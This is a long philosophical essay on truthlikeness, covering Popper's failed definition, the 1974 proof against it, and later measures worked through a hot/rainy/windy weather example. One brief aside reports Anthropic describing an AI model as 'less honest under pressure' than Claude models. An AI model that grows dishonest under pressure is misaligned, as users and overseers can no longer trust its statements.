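# Truthlikeness: measuring approach to a target that cannot be reached

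## What it means for one falsehood to be nearer the truth than another

Truthlikeness, or verisimilitude, is how close a statement or theory is to the whole truth about some matter. Philosophers have been trying to define it since about 1960. The idea rests on the ordinary judgement that two answers to a question can both be wrong while one is much less wrong than the other.

The solar system has 8 planets. The answers 9 and 9 billion are both false, but 9 is much closer to the truth. "Between 7 and 9" and "0 or more" are both true, but only the first is useful. These examples come from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Truthlikeness* (2001), an entry that the philosophers Graham Oddie and Gustavo Cevolani revised in 2022. The entry also compares a true statement, "the number of planets is less than 9 or greater than 9", with its false negation, "there are exactly 9 planets". The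 false statement is arguably closer to the whole truth, because it is off by only one, while the true statement leaves almost every number open. Philosophers dispute this judgement more than the others, and some definitions of truthlikeness rule it out.

Numerical errors are easy to compare by subtraction, but many false claims are not numerical. Physicists once thought atoms were fundamental, and later thought protons, neutrons and electrons were. If the standard model, the current theory of particle physics, is right, both views are false, but the later one still seems closer to the truth. It may even be closer than "electrons are fundamental or they are not", which is true whatever the physics and so tells physicists nothing. The false claim "electrons are not fundamental", however, would be further from the truth than that uninformative statement.

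### Why the idea is needed

Anyone who holds three views about science at once needs a notion of one falsehood being nearer the truth than another. Realism is the view that inquiry aims at truth, and that there is a truth to find whether or not anyone finds it. Fallibilism is the view that our theories, including the best current ones, are probably false. Optimism is the view that inquiry still makes progress towards the truth.

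The history of science gives fallibilists plenty of evidence. The Copernican revolution overthrew Ptolemy's astronomy, and relativity and quantum theory replaced Newton's mechanics, which most scientists had believed true for two centuries. If we can only call theories true or false, this history is a series of equally false theories, and an optimist cannot say what improved. The three views are compatible only if one false theory can be closer to the truth than another.

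Oddie's book chapter *Truthlikeness* considers what happens when someone gives up realism, optimism or fallibilism. An anti-realist can define truth as whatever inquiry would yield in the long run. False theories along the way are then not a problem, because the definition guarantees that inquiry will reach the truth. A pessimist can concede that science makes no progress. Giving up fallibilism is harder, because it would mean going back to a picture of science as a growing stock of certified truths. Niiniluoto notes in *Optimistic Realism about Scientific Progress* that most philosophers now think the history of science has refuted that picture.

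One could also keep the idea of progress but measure it by something other than truth, such as accurate prediction or useful technology. Oddie calls this "conceptual vandalism". The phrase is harsh, since antirealists have worked-out accounts of progress as empirical success or problem-solving. But those accounts don't explain what it means to say that Newton was nearer the truth than Ptolemy.

Thomas Kuhn, the historian and philosopher of scientific revolutions, asked whether it helps to imagine "one full, objective, true account of nature" and to measure science by its approach to that. Niiniluoto answers with a comparison from arithmetic. Every finite number is infinitely far from infinity, so 5 and 7 are equally far from it, but 7 is closer than 5 to 10. Similarly, comparing two theories does not require a final account of everything, only the complete true answer that can be stated in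 a vocabulary rich enough to express both. This is a good reply, but it makes the comparison depend heavily on the vocabulary, and nothing so far guarantees that two vocabularies would give the same ranking.

### Quine's objection

Charles Peirce, the founder of pragmatism, came close to defining truth as the ideal theory that scientific method approaches as a limit. In *Word and Object* (1960), the American philosopher W. V. O. Quine objected that this involved "a faulty use of numerical analogy", because a limit depends on the notion of "nearer than", "which is defined for numbers and not for theories".

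The numbers 1/2, 3/4, 7/8 and so on approach the limit 1 because the gap halves at each step and eventually becomes smaller than any given positive number. If the theories of Ptolemy, Copernicus and Newton replace the numbers, "gap" no longer has a definite meaning, because it is unclear what would be subtracted from what. Quine also objected that countless theories might tie for best, leaving no single ideal theory. This objection is more damaging to Peirce than to a realist, who does not define truth by the outcome of inquiry.

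It is fair to ask for a definition of nearness, but the complaint does not prove that one is impossible. *Quine and the limit assumption in Peirce's theory of truth* (1998), a short reply in *Philosophical Studies*, argues that Quine's own theory of knowledge contains the materials for one. In the same year as Quine's book, Karl Popper, the philosopher best known for the view that science advances by refuting its theories, proposed a definition that compares theories by their true and false consequences. Judging which theory is nearer the truth is also different from measuring how near it is. A decorator can tell which of two paint samples better matches a wall without putting a number on either match, and much of what a realist wants to say about Newton and Ptolemy needs only such a ranking.

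The claim that one AI model is closer to honesty than another likewise compares two things that both miss the target. Anthropic made such a comparison when it described its model Mythos 5.1 as "less honest under pressure than recent Claude models".

### What closeness is, how to know it, and why it matters

Philosophers distinguish three problems about truthlikeness that are easy to confuse. The logical problem is to define closeness to the truth. The epistemological problem is to explain how anyone could know that one theory is closer than another when nobody has the whole truth to compare them with. The axiological problem is to explain why closeness to the truth is worth having.

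How close a claim is to the truth does not depend on how, or whether, anyone finds out. There are eight planets, but astronomers in 1800 knew of only seven, since nobody identified Neptune until 1846. An astronomer who said in 1800 that there were exactly seven was off by one, and an ancient one who said five was off by three, though neither could have known it. Oddie (1996), in *Truthlikeness*, an earlier encyclopedia article, makes the general point that truthlikeness depends only on the content of the theory and on the world, and is no more a matter of knowledge than truth is. Popper agreed. In a passage that Johansson (2016) quotes in *In Defense of the Notion of Truthlikeness*, he wanted to be able to speak of better and worse approximations to truth "without fear of talking nonsense", but he declined to offer a criterion for applying the notion, adding that there is none for truth either.

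Closeness to the truth is valuable partly because it is useful. True beliefs help people get what they want. For example, someone who correctly believes that a glass holds safe water can drink from it without harm. A belief that is nearly right will often serve nearly as well. But people also want to know things that won't affect what they do, such as the number of planets (for most of us), and usefulness doesn't explain why closeness matters in those cases.

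The Brier score, a well-known way of scoring beliefs, gives no credit for being close to the truth. It takes each possible answer to a question, including partial answers such as "7 or 8", and compares a person's confidence in it with 1 if the answer is true and 0 if it is false. It then adds up the squared differences, and a lower total is better. If every answer has equal weight, someone who is certain that there are 9 planets gets the same score as someone who is certain that there are 9 billion.

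The philosopher James Joyce, who defends scores that depend only on truth values and confidence, replied in 1998 that a falsehood nearer the truth gets credit through the true beliefs that accompany it. For example, someone who believes, as Kepler did, that the Earth's orbit is an ellipse will also believe, correctly, that the Earth's distance from the Sun varies with the seasons. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry rejects this defence, and the arithmetic supports the rejection. Any two complete false answers to a question have the same number of true consequences and the same number of false ones, so a count that treats all answers alike cannot rank one above the other. Someone who thinks it better to believe in 9 planets than in 9 billion needs truthlikeness, or something very like it, to explain why.

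### Probability and vagueness

Probability also comes in degrees, and people have long confused it with truthlikeness. The statement that the number of planets is 0 or more has the highest possible probability, but it is useless as a description of the solar system. The whole truth rules out more than any other true statement, so on incomplete evidence no other true statement is less probable, yet it has the highest possible truthlikeness. *Why truthlikeness is not probability or vagueness*, a supplement to the main entry in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, attributes the confusion to two similar-sounding ideas, how far something seems to be true (probability) and how similar it is to the truth (truthlikeness). A statement can also be true without being *the* truth, which is the complete answer to the question under inquiry.

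Closeness to the truth is also different from vagueness. Suppose Alan is exactly 179 cm tall. "Alan is exactly 178 cm tall" is precise and clearly false, but close to the truth. "Alan is tall" is vague, and for a man of that height it is neither clearly true nor clearly false. If vague statements have degrees of truth, this one has a fairly high degree, but it would be much less useful to a tailor than the false figure.

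Some graded measures of a false statement's merits do not measure truthlikeness, either. In *A Theory of Partial Truth for Scientific Statements*, Romero (2026) scores a quantitative claim between 0 and 1 by the gap between the value it asserts and the value the evidence supports. For a compound claim, he averages the scores of its parts, weighted by relevance. "178 cm" would score very high on most scales. But Romero is measuring how well particular testable claims fit the facts, which he distinguishes from the distance between an entire theory and the complete truth.

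### Eight kinds of weather

It is easier to be exact about that distance with a subject small enough to write out in full. The usual toy example in this literature describes the weather by whether it is hot (*h*), rainy (*r*) and windy (*w*). "Not hot" counts as cold, "not rainy" as dry and "not windy" as still. The symbol ¬ stands for "not", ∧ for "and", and ∨ for "or". A framework is a chosen set of basic features like this one, and a world is one complete way things could be according to the framework. Three features with two options each give 2 × 2 × 2 = 8 worlds.

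| World | In symbols | In words |
|---|---|---|
| 1 (actual) | h∧r∧w | hot, rainy, windy |
| 2 | h∧r∧¬w | hot, rainy, still |
| 3 | h∧¬r∧w | hot, dry, windy |
| 4 | h∧¬r∧¬w | hot, dry, still |
| 5 | ¬h∧r∧w | cold, rainy, windy |
| 6 | ¬h∧r∧¬w | cold, rainy, still |
| 7 | ¬h∧¬r∧w | cold, dry, windy |
| 8 | ¬h∧¬r∧¬w | cold, dry, still |

Assume throughout that world 1 is the actual one: it is in fact hot, rainy and windy.

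A statement allows certain worlds and rules out any others. The statement *h* allows worlds 1 to 4, and h∧r allows only 1 and 2. A statement is true if it allows the actual world. One statement is a logical consequence of another if it holds in every world that the other allows, so *h* is a consequence of h∧r. Because h∧r is not also a consequence of *h*, it is logically stronger than *h*. A tautology such as h∨¬h is the weakest kind of statement. It allows all eight worlds, so it gives no information about the weather. A theory, in the technical sense that Popper took from the logician Alfred Tarski, is a set of statements that contains all its own logical consequences. Even *h*, together with everything that follows from it, is a theory in this sense.

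The whole truth is the statement h∧r∧w. It allows only the actual world, world 1, and every true statement in the framework follows from it. Since a statement can allow any selection of the eight worlds, there are 2⁸ = 256 statements with different meanings. Half of them, 128, allow world 1 and are therefore true, but only one is the whole truth. It is whole only relative to the framework, which leaves out details such as how hot it is and whether the wind comes from the north.

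Suppose the weather is hot, rainy and windy, and three forecasters get it wrong. The first predicts cold, rainy and windy weather, the second cold, dry and windy, and the third cold, dry and still. Almost anyone would rank the first forecast nearest the truth and the third furthest from it, because they contain one, two and three mistakes respectively. In this simple case, the logical problem is to turn that ranking into a definition that also covers less complete forecasts, such as "cold" or "hot or dry".

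Attempts to solve the problem of truthlikeness fall into three families. The content approach makes truthlikeness depend on whether a theory is true and how logically strong it is. The consequence approach counts a theory's true consequences in its favour and its false ones against it, but only those that pass some test of relevance. The likeness approach compares the worlds that a theory allows with the actual world and measures how similar they are. The first two families descend from Popper's definition, which counted every consequence of a theory.

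## Popper's definition and the proof that it fails

Popper had once shared Quine's worry. In *Conjectures and Refutations* (1962), he admitted that he used to feel "a twinge of bad conscience" when he described science as getting nearer to the truth, because the phrase seemed vague and metaphysical compared with Tarski's exact account of truth. He compared these misgivings with Quine's in a footnote. But he still wanted to say that a new theory had improved on an old one, even when later experiments refuted the new one too. In a later passage that Johansson quotes, he gave the example of Einstein, who sometimes wished to say that his own theory of gravity was not true but a better approximation than Newton's. Popper wanted to be able to say such things "with a good conscience".

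Popper started from cases in which one theory seems to fit the facts better than another. The better theory might, for example, make more precise claims that survive more precise tests, explain more facts, or pass tests that the other failed. In every case he listed, the better theory also has more content, meaning that it tells us more, so he looked for a definition that combined truth with content.

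### Truth content and falsity content

For Popper, the content of a statement is the class of everything that follows from it logically. Only truths follow from a true statement, but a false statement has consequences of both kinds. "It always rains on Sundays" is false, yet it entails that it rained last Sunday, which may well be true. Popper called a theory's true consequences its truth content and its false consequences its falsity content. According to his definition, theory A is nearer the truth than theory B if and only if either

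- A has more truth content than B and no more falsity content, or
- A has less falsity content than B and no less truth content.

"More" here refers to inclusion rather than number, since a theory in any rich language has infinitely many consequences of each kind. A has more truth content than B if A entails every truth that B entails and at least one other. Popper assumed that the two theories' contents were comparable in this way. Mapping Ignorance's *Closer to the truth (1)* combines both clauses into one condition: A entails all of B's truths, B entails all of A's falsehoods, and at least one of these inclusions is strict, meaning that the larger set contains something the smaller one lacks.

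The definition gets a good deal right. Of two true statements, it puts the stronger one nearer the truth, a principle known as the value of content for truths. If the weather is hot, rainy and windy, "hot and rainy" is nearer the truth than "hot", and a tautology is the furthest from it of all true statements. The whole truth ranks above every other statement, true or false, because it implies every truth and no falsehoods.

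The definition can also rank some false statements against true ones. For example, all the true consequences of the false forecast "cold, rainy and windy" follow from "rainy and windy", which has no false consequences, so "rainy and windy" is nearer the truth. More generally, the truth content of a false theory is always nearer the truth than the theory itself. Miller (1977), in *On Distance from the Truth as a True Distance*, calls this "surely desirable in any theory of verisimilitude".

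All these verdicts involve at least one true statement, but Popper thought the idea mattered most when every available theory is known to be false. His main example was Newton's improvement on Kepler. Newton's theory predicted small deviations from Kepler's laws, and observation confirmed them, so the known errors in Kepler's theory were not part of Newton's. Popper also thought that Newton's truth content "could not have shrunk", because Kepler's laws followed from Newton's theory as a first approximation. If both claims were right, the second clause of the definition would make Newton's theory nearer the truth than Kepler's, even after Einstein.

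### The proof

In 1974 Pavel Tichý, David Miller and John Harris each published a proof that, by Popper's definition, one false theory cannot be nearer the truth than another. The notes to Oddie (1986), in *Popper on Truthlikeness*, record that Carl Hempel had proved a slightly more restricted version in 1970 but had not published it. Smith (1984), in *What is Wrong with Verisimilitude*, gives the exact result, that one theory can be nearer the truth than another by Popper's definition only if the nearer one contains no false sentences.

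Oddie and Cevolani (2022) set out the short proof in two halves in *Why Popper's definition of truthlikeness fails*. Let A be a false theory and let *f* be any falsehood that A entails. The symbol → means "if … then" in the logician's sense, so *f*→*g* is true whenever *f* is false or *g* is true.

Suppose first that A has a truth that B lacks.

1. Call this truth *a*. A entails *a*, and B does not.
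2. A entails both *a* and *f*, so A entails *a*∧*f*.
3. *a*∧*f* is false, because *f* is false.
4. If B entailed *a*∧*f*, B would also entail *a*, and it does not.
5. So A has a falsehood that B lacks, namely *a*∧*f*.

Now suppose that A avoids one of B's falsehoods.

1. Call this falsehood *g*. B entails *g*, and A does not.
2. *f*→*g* is true, because *f* is false.
3. B entails *g*, so B entails *f*→*g*.
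4. If A entailed *f*→*g*, then A, which also entails *f*, would entail *g*, and it does not.
5. So B has a truth that A lacks, namely *f*→*g*.

To be nearer the truth than B, A must add a truth or avoid a falsehood. But if it adds a truth, it also adds a falsehood, and if it avoids a falsehood, it also loses a truth. So A is not nearer the truth than B.

Both halves of the proof depend on closure, meaning that a theory contains all its own consequences. Closure puts *a*∧*f* into A in step 2 of the first half and *f*→*g* into B in step 3 of the second, and step 4 of each half uses it again. The second half also needs the set of truths to be complete, meaning that it contains every statement or its negation. Popper counted a statement as false if it was not among the truths. Since *f* is false in this sense, completeness guarantees that ¬*f* is among the truths, and *f*→*g* follows from ¬*f*.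 The first half doesn't need completeness, because if *a*∧*f* were among the truths, *f* would be too.

The two halves also show why the definition fails. If A is false and entails all of B's truths, then by the second half it also entails all of B's falsehoods, so A is at least as strong as B. If B entails all of A's falsehoods, then by the first half it also entails all of A's truths, so B is at least as strong as A. Popper's definition requires both conditions, which makes each theory at least as strong as the other, so A and B are the same theory.

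In the case of Newton and Kepler, let *f* be Newton's false prediction about the slow rotation of Mercury's orbit, and let *g* be Kepler's false claim that the planets move in exact ellipses. Newton's theory does not entail *g*. But the conditional "if Newton's prediction about Mercury is right, the planets move in exact ellipses" is true because the prediction is wrong. Kepler's theory entails this conditional and Newton's does not. So moving from Kepler's theory to Newton's loses truth content in Popper's sense, although the lost consequence is of no interest to astronomers. A natural response is to stop counting such consequences, as some later repairs do.

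It follows that no false theory is nearer the truth than any other false theory, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy calls the relative worthlessness of all falsehoods. This defeats the purpose of the definition, which Popper wanted for comparing false theories. The same proof also shows that no false theory is nearer the truth than a tautology (the absolute worthlessness of falsehoods), because it nowhere requires B to be false. By Popper's definition, "there are 9 planets" is no nearer the truth than "there are 0 or more". Usually the tautology is not nearer either, because the false statement has both more truth content and more falsity content.

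The problem is worse for richer languages. Miller reports that among theories that can be axiomatised, meaning roughly that a list of axioms generates them, only true ones are comparable. The reason is simple if no such list can generate the whole truth. Suppose a true theory B contained every true consequence of some falsehood *f*. For each truth *x*, "*f* or *x*" is one of those consequences, so adding ¬*f* to B would yield *x*. The enlarged theory would then generate every truth, which no axiomatised theory can do. In such a language, even the sensible verdict that "rainy and windy" is closer to the truth than "cold, rainy and windy" has no counterpart among axiomatised theories.

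### The forecasts again

The weather example illustrates both halves of the proof. Let A be the forecast "cold, rainy and windy", which makes one mistake, and let B be "cold, dry and still", which makes three. A entails the truth that it is rainy, and B doesn't. But A also entails "cold and rainy", a falsehood that B doesn't entail. B entails the falsehood that it is still, and A doesn't. But B also entails "if it is cold, it is still", which is true because it is not cold, and which A doesn't entail. So by Popper's definition, neither forecast is nearer the truth.

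Counting consequences doesn't help, because every complete false forecast has 64 true ones and 64 false ones, however many mistakes it makes. Such a forecast allows only one of the eight worlds. Its consequences must allow that world too, but may allow or rule out each of the other seven, so it has 2⁷ = 128 consequences with different meanings. The 64 that also allow the actual world are true, and the rest are false.

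| Statement | Worlds allowed | True consequences | False consequences |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hot, rainy and windy (the whole truth) | 1 | 128 | 0 |
| Hot and rainy | 2 | 64 | 0 |
| Hot | 4 | 16 | 0 |
| Hot or not hot | 8 | 1 | 0 |
| Cold, rainy and windy | 1 | 64 | 64 |
| Cold, dry and windy | 1 | 64 | 64 |
| Cold, dry and still | 1 | 64 | 64 |
| Cold and dry | 2 | 32 | 32 |
| Cold | 4 | 8 | 8 |

Every false statement in the framework has equal numbers of true and false consequences, because each false consequence can be paired with the true one that allows the same worlds plus the actual one. Subtracting the number of false consequences from the number of true ones would therefore score every false statement zero. The forecasts with one and three mistakes each have 32 true and 32 false consequences that the other lacks. Neither forecast's set of true consequences includes the other's, and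 the same holds for their false consequences, so comparing these sets by inclusion can't rank the forecasts either.

### Popper's numerical definition

Popper also proposed a numerical measure, which subtracts the size of a theory's falsity content from the size of its truth content. He measured size by improbability rather than by counting. Write *t* for the whole truth and p(A) for the probability of A before any evidence comes in. The strongest truth that A entails is "A or *t*", so he measured truth content as 1 − p(A∨*t*). For falsity content he used 1 − p(A | A∨*t*), where the bar means "given". This is how improbable A remains once we grant all its true consequences. He then divided the difference by a factor that keeps the result between −1 and 1:

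Vs(A) = [p(A | A∨*t*) − p(A∨*t*)] / [p(A | A∨*t*) + p(A∨*t*)]

Vs stands for verisimilitude. A tautology scores 0 and a contradiction scores −1.

Popper gave some examples with a die. Suppose it lands on 4 and the guess was 5. The strongest truth that the guess entails is "5 or 4", which has probability 1/3, and the probability of 5 given "5 or 4" is 1/2. The score is (1/2 − 1/3) / (1/2 + 1/3) = 1/5. A guess of 6 also scores 1/5, and "5 or 6" scores 1/7. Unlike the first definition, this one ranks some falsehoods above others, and it ranks some above a tautology.

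For a die, it seems right that 5 and 6 tie, because the numbers are only labels. Popper saw that in other cases 5 would be a better guess than 6, and he adjusted the calculation for those cases. Since 5 lies between 4 and 6, he replaced "6 or 4" with "6 or 5 or 4" when scoring the guess of 6, which reduced its score to −1/5 and gave the right order. But "6 or 5 or 4" is not the strongest truth that the guess entails, so the improvement comes from a judgement about which numbers are close to each other, which the definition of content does not supply.

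Without that adjustment, the score of a false theory depends only on its own probability and the probability of the whole truth. If all eight kinds of weather are equally probable, every complete but false forecast scores 1/3. The true statement "hot" also scores 1/3, so it ties with "cold, dry and still", which is wrong about everything. The true statement "hot or rainy" scores only 1/7. I can think of no use for a measure of closeness to the truth that gives a higher score to the completely mistaken forecast.

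Critics attacked this version in 1974 as well. The philosopher Stephen Thornton, in a passage quoted in Critical Rationalism's *Popper on verisimilitude*, writes that false theories can never meet Popper's conditions "whether in quantitative and qualitative terms". The formulas support his claim, because as a false theory becomes less probable, its truth content and falsity content both grow, so neither can improve while the other stays the same. The subtraction still ranks theories, but only by weighing one content against the other, without accounting for how far a theory is from the facts.

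### Popper's reaction

Popper (1983), in *Realism and the Aim of Science*, wrote that he had accepted the criticism "within minutes of its presentation" and had wondered why he hadn't seen the mistake himself. He came to think that science could manage without a formal definition. Others considered the failure more serious. The Critical Rationalism post recounts how the writer's friend in philosophy announced in 1974, "with malicious glee", that Popper's programme was in ruins.

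That was an exaggeration. When Popper introduced the definition, he said it would not change his account of how scientists should test theories, and the proof does not affect that account. But he had also hoped the definition would strengthen his theory of what science aims at, and he conceded that it did not.

### Counting truth content alone

Popper was also tempted by a simpler definition that ignores falsity content. Under it, A is nearer the truth than B if A entails every truth that B entails and at least one more. True statements keep their earlier order, and some false theories now rank above others.

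The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry adds that no falsehood is nearer the truth than a tautology on this version either, but that does not follow from the definition it gives. "Cold, rainy and windy" entails that it is rainy, which is true and which no tautology entails, so the false forecast is nearer the truth. The simpler definition does lose one of the original's better results, because a false theory is now exactly as near the truth as its own truth content. Despite the mistake about the temperature, "cold, rainy and windy" ranks equal to "rainy and windy".

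A more serious problem is that, of two false theories, the one nearer the truth is now always the logically stronger one. This follows from the second half of the proof, which shows that a false theory that entails all of another's truths also entails all of its falsehoods. Anyone who knows that a theory is false can therefore bring it nearer the truth by adding any claim that doesn't already follow from it. In the entry's example, "there are nine planets, and all of them are made of green cheese" counts as nearer the truth than "there are nine planets". Philosophers call this the child's play objection, because a child could improve a false theory this way.

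The green cheese claim helps because it adds true consequences, such as "the planets are made of green cheese or there are eight of them". This is true because there are eight planets, and it does not follow from the claim that there are nine. The weather example works the same way. "Cold" has 8 true consequences, "cold and dry" has 32, and "cold, dry and still" has 64. Each addition is another mistake, yet by this definition it brings the forecast nearer the truth. Popper's numerical scores also rise, from about 0.12 to 0.28 to 0.33.

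Ranking false theories by strength also ignores what the world is like. If we know that two weather forecasts are false and that one entails the other, we can rank them without knowing anything more about the weather. Miller arrived at the same ranking in 1977 when he tried to define truthlikeness through distances between theories, and wrote that there were "plenty of reasons for being unhappy" with it.

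If we keep adding claims, we eventually contradict ourselves. A contradiction entails every statement, including every truth, so it has the largest possible truth content. Popper noted this in 1962 and found it unobjectionable, because everything does follow from a contradiction. His numerical definition also gave a contradiction the largest possible falsity content, and so the lowest possible score. If we drop falsity content from the definition, "it is hot and it is not hot" counts as being as near the truth as the whole truth.

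## Repairs that keep counting content or consequences

Popper's closest successors kept both truth and falsity in the comparison but changed what they compared. David Miller and the Dutch philosopher Theo Kuipers compared the possibilities that theories allow. Others still compared consequences but excluded most of them.

### Comparing the possibilities that theories allow

Miller and Kuipers measure how far apart two statements are by their symmetric difference, the set of worlds that exactly one of them allows. This is (A − B) ∪ (B − A), where A − B contains the worlds that A allows and B does not. We can compare these sets by inclusion, as Popper did with consequences, or by size. Size meets the conditions for a distance. It is zero only between statements that allow the same worlds, it is the same from A to B as from B to A, and it is never greater than the sum of the distances from A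 and B to a third statement.

In the weather example, "hot" differs from the whole truth on worlds 2, 3 and 4, so its distance is 3. "Cold, rainy and windy" allows only world 5, so it differs on worlds 1 and 5 and its distance is 2. The tautology "hot or not hot" is at distance 7. A false forecast can therefore be closer to the truth than a tautology, which Popper's definition never permitted. But "cold, dry and still", which allows only world 8, is also at distance 2.

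In general, a true statement that allows *k* worlds is at distance *k* − 1, and a false one is at distance *k* + 1. "There are ten planets" and "there are ten billion planets" each allow a single wrong number, so both are at distance 2. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy argues that changing the formula cannot fix an account that relies only on truth value and strength, because any such account treats two false statements of equal strength alike. On such an account, "there are eight planets" would be equally far from the truth in a solar system with nine planets and in one with a thousand.

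Strength is a poor guide to truthlikeness among false statements. If stronger falsehoods are closer to the truth, the green cheese objection returns, as it does for accounts that compare symmetric differences by inclusion. If stronger falsehoods are further from the truth, "hot, rainy and still" is further from it than "still", although it adds two truths and no new mistake.

The approach does better with a different target. In *A coherent trio of, distance and size based, measures for nomic and actual truthlikeness*, Kuipers distinguishes the truth about what is actual from the nomic truth, which is about what is physically possible. His example is a circuit with four switches and a bulb. The bulb lights exactly when switch 4 is on and either switch 3 is on or switches 1 and 2 both are. There are 2⁵ = 32 conceivable combinations of switches and bulb, but each setting of the switches fixes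 whether the bulb is lit, so the target is now the set of the 16 combinations that are physically possible.

Suppose one engineer thinks the bulb lights exactly when switches 3 and 4 are both on, and another thinks it never lights. The first is wrong about one of the 16 switch settings. The second is wrong about five, including that one. Each wrong setting adds two states to the symmetric difference: the possible state that the theory excludes and the impossible one it allows. The differences therefore have 2 and 10 members, and the larger contains the smaller. The first theory is nearer the truth even when compared by inclusion, although both theories are false, both allow 16 states and neither entails the other. For theories that are mainly about laws, this is an improvement on Popper.

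The measure also gives the same results when the vocabulary changes, provided the worlds stay the same. But it treats all wrongly admitted states alike, however little they resemble anything possible. Kuipers's newer measures multiply a comparison of sizes by a comparison of likeness. When the target is the actual weather, his score for what a theory excludes is the likeness between the actual world and the nearest world the theory allows, divided by the number of worlds it allows. If likeness is the share of features that two worlds have in common, "cold, rainy and windy" scores 2/3 and "cold, dry and still" scores 0. This order is right, but it comes from the likeness factor, which does not measure content.

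### Consequences worth counting

Defenders of the consequence approach, which admits only relevant consequences, think Popper counted the same things twice. The proof against his account relied on two compounds, *a*∧*f* and *f*→*g*. The first joins a truth and a falsehood that we have already counted. The second is equivalent to "not *f*, or *g*", which is *g* weakened by an arbitrary alternative. For example, if we have already counted exact ellipses against Kepler, it is odd to give him credit for the conditional about Mercury that follows from them.

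Any rule of relevance must select consequences that jointly entail the whole theory. Otherwise the comparison ignores part of the theory's content. The simplest rule, which admits only basic statements (*h*, *r*, *w* and their negations), fails this test. "Hot or rainy" is true and "cold or dry" is false, but neither entails any basic statement, so the rule treats both as if they had no content. In 1994 Burger and Heidema proposed admitting any statement built with "and" and "or" from true basic statements alone, or from false ones alone. Their rule admits both examples, but "cold or rainy" and "hot or dry" still have no relevant consequences, because each combines a true basic statement with a false one.

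The philosophers Gerhard Schurz and Paul Weingartner solved this problem in 1987 by admitting disjunctions of basic statements, mixed or not, as relevant consequences. A single basic statement counts as a disjunction with one member. They keep only the strongest disjunctions that follow from a theory, so "hot" does not also get credit for "hot or windy". The theory "hot, or else rainy and windy" has two relevant consequences, "hot or rainy" and "hot or windy", which together are equivalent to it. In a language like that of the weather example, every statement is equivalent to its relevant consequences taken together.

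Theory A is then nearer the truth than theory B if A's true relevant consequences entail all of B's, B's false ones entail all of A's, and at least one of these entailments does not hold in reverse. When *h* and *r* are true, this gives

h∧¬r > ¬r > ¬h∧¬r

where > means "is nearer the truth than". "Hot and dry" beats "dry" because it adds a truth and no further falsehood, and "dry" beats "cold and dry" because it avoids a falsehood and loses no relevant truth. The three forecasts with one, two and three mistakes also come out in the right order. A false theory no longer improves when someone adds a claim about green cheese.

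The comparison still cannot place any falsehood above any truth, even an empty one, because true statements have no false consequences at all. So Newton's theory is no nearer the truth than "it is hot or it is not". In 2010 Schurz and Weingartner answered this objection by giving each relevant consequence a weight and adding up the weights. In a framework with *n* features, a true disjunction of *k* basic statements, *v* of them true, contributes

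(*v*/*k*) × (*n* − *k* + 1)!/*n*!

where *n*! is the product of the whole numbers from 1 to *n*. A false disjunction contributes −(*n* − *k* + 1)!/*n*!. A single basic statement therefore counts as 1 or −1, and longer disjunctions count for less because they say less. "Cold, rainy and windy" scores −1 + 1 + 1 = 1, which is well above the tautology's 0.

### Partial information

"Hot or rainy" does not entail that it is hot, but it makes heat more likely. It is hot in half of the eight worlds, and in four of the six that the statement allows. Cevolani and Festa (2020), in *A partial consequence account of truthlikeness*, use such shifts to measure what a statement tells us about each basic feature, whether or not it settles the matter. Write m(b | A) for the share of the worlds allowed by A in which the basic statement *b* holds. The information that A gives about *b* is

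inf(A, b) = 2 × (m(b | A) − 1/2)

This is 1 if A entails *b*, −1 if A entails its negation, and 0 if A leaves the odds even. To find the truthlikeness of A, Cevolani and Festa add up its information in favour of basic truths, subtract its information in favour of basic falsehoods, and divide by the number of features, *n*. Since information in favour of a falsehood is information against the corresponding truth, the result is simply an average over the true basic statements:

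vs(A) = (1/*n*) × Σ inf(A, b), for each true basic statement *b*

For "hot or rainy", four of the six allowed worlds are hot, so the information about heat is 2 × (4/6 − 1/2) = 1/3. The information about rain is also 1/3. Half of the allowed worlds are windy, so the information about wind is 0. The score is (1/3 + 1/3 + 0)/3 = 2/9, or about 0.22.

The table compares the three numerical measures. A theory is nearer the truth if it has a lower symmetric difference or a higher score on either of the other two measures.

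| Statement | Symmetric difference | Schurz and Weingartner | Cevolani and Festa |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hot, rainy and windy (the whole truth) | 0 | 3 | 1 |
| Hot and rainy | 1 | 2 | 2/3 |
| Hot | 3 | 1 | 1/3 |
| Hot or dry | 5 | 1/6 | 0 |
| Hot, dry or windy | 6 | 1/9 | 1/21 |
| Hot or not hot | 7 | 0 | 0 |
| Cold, rainy and windy | 2 | 1 | 1/3 |
| Cold | 5 | −1 | −1/3 |
| Cold, dry and still | 2 | −3 | −1 |
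| Cold, dry or still | 8 | −1/6 | −1/7 |

The worst statement in the table by the symmetric difference is "cold, dry or still", which rules out only the actual weather. The worst by the other two measures is "cold, dry and still", which is wrong about everything. Cevolani and Festa credit Sjoerd Zwart with first noticing, in 2001, that content and likeness accounts disagree about what is furthest from the truth.

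Cevolani and Festa designed their measure within the consequence approach, but they proved that it ranks all statements exactly as Tichý and Oddie's average measure does. The average measure is the average likeness to the actual world of the worlds that a statement allows, and vs(A) is twice this average minus 1. A grid shows why the rankings agree. For "hot or rainy", the grid has a row for each of the six allowed worlds, a column for each of the three true features, and a tick wherever a world has the feature. There are 4 ticks under "hot", 4 under "rainy" and 3 under "windy", or 11 out of a possible 18. Cevolani and Festa count the ticks by column, to find how often each truth holds, while a likeness theorist counts them by row, to find how much each world has in common with the actual one. Both counts give the same total, and 2 × 11/18 − 1 is again 2/9.

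Cevolani and Festa's measure inherits these rankings, along with a result that Popper would have rejected. "Hot or dry" entails "hot, dry or windy", and both are true, but the weaker statement scores higher. The stronger one supports a truth (hot) and a falsehood (dry) equally, and these cancel out, while the weaker one also slightly supports a second truth (windy). Schurz and Weingartner's weights give the stronger statement 1/6 and the weaker one 1/9, and so satisfy the principle of the value of content for truths. Cevolani and Festa's measure satisfies it only in special cases, such as when both statements are conjunctions of basic truths.

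Whether weakening a falsehood brings it closer to the truth is also disputed. Suppose the weather is hot and windy, and a forecaster retreats from "cold" to "cold or still". Schurz and Weingartner call this an improvement, because the new forecast asserts less that is false and gives up no relevant truth. (For the same reason their definition places ¬h∨¬r above ¬r, although the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy lists the two the other way round.) Cevolani and Festa agree, but they report that Niiniluoto does not. In his view the second forecast is less informative and its best guess is no closer to the truth, since the nearest weather that each forecast allows differs from the actual weather in one respect. Tichý and Oddie's likeness measure also ranks the second forecast higher, so the dispute doesn't just divide consequence accounts from likeness accounts.

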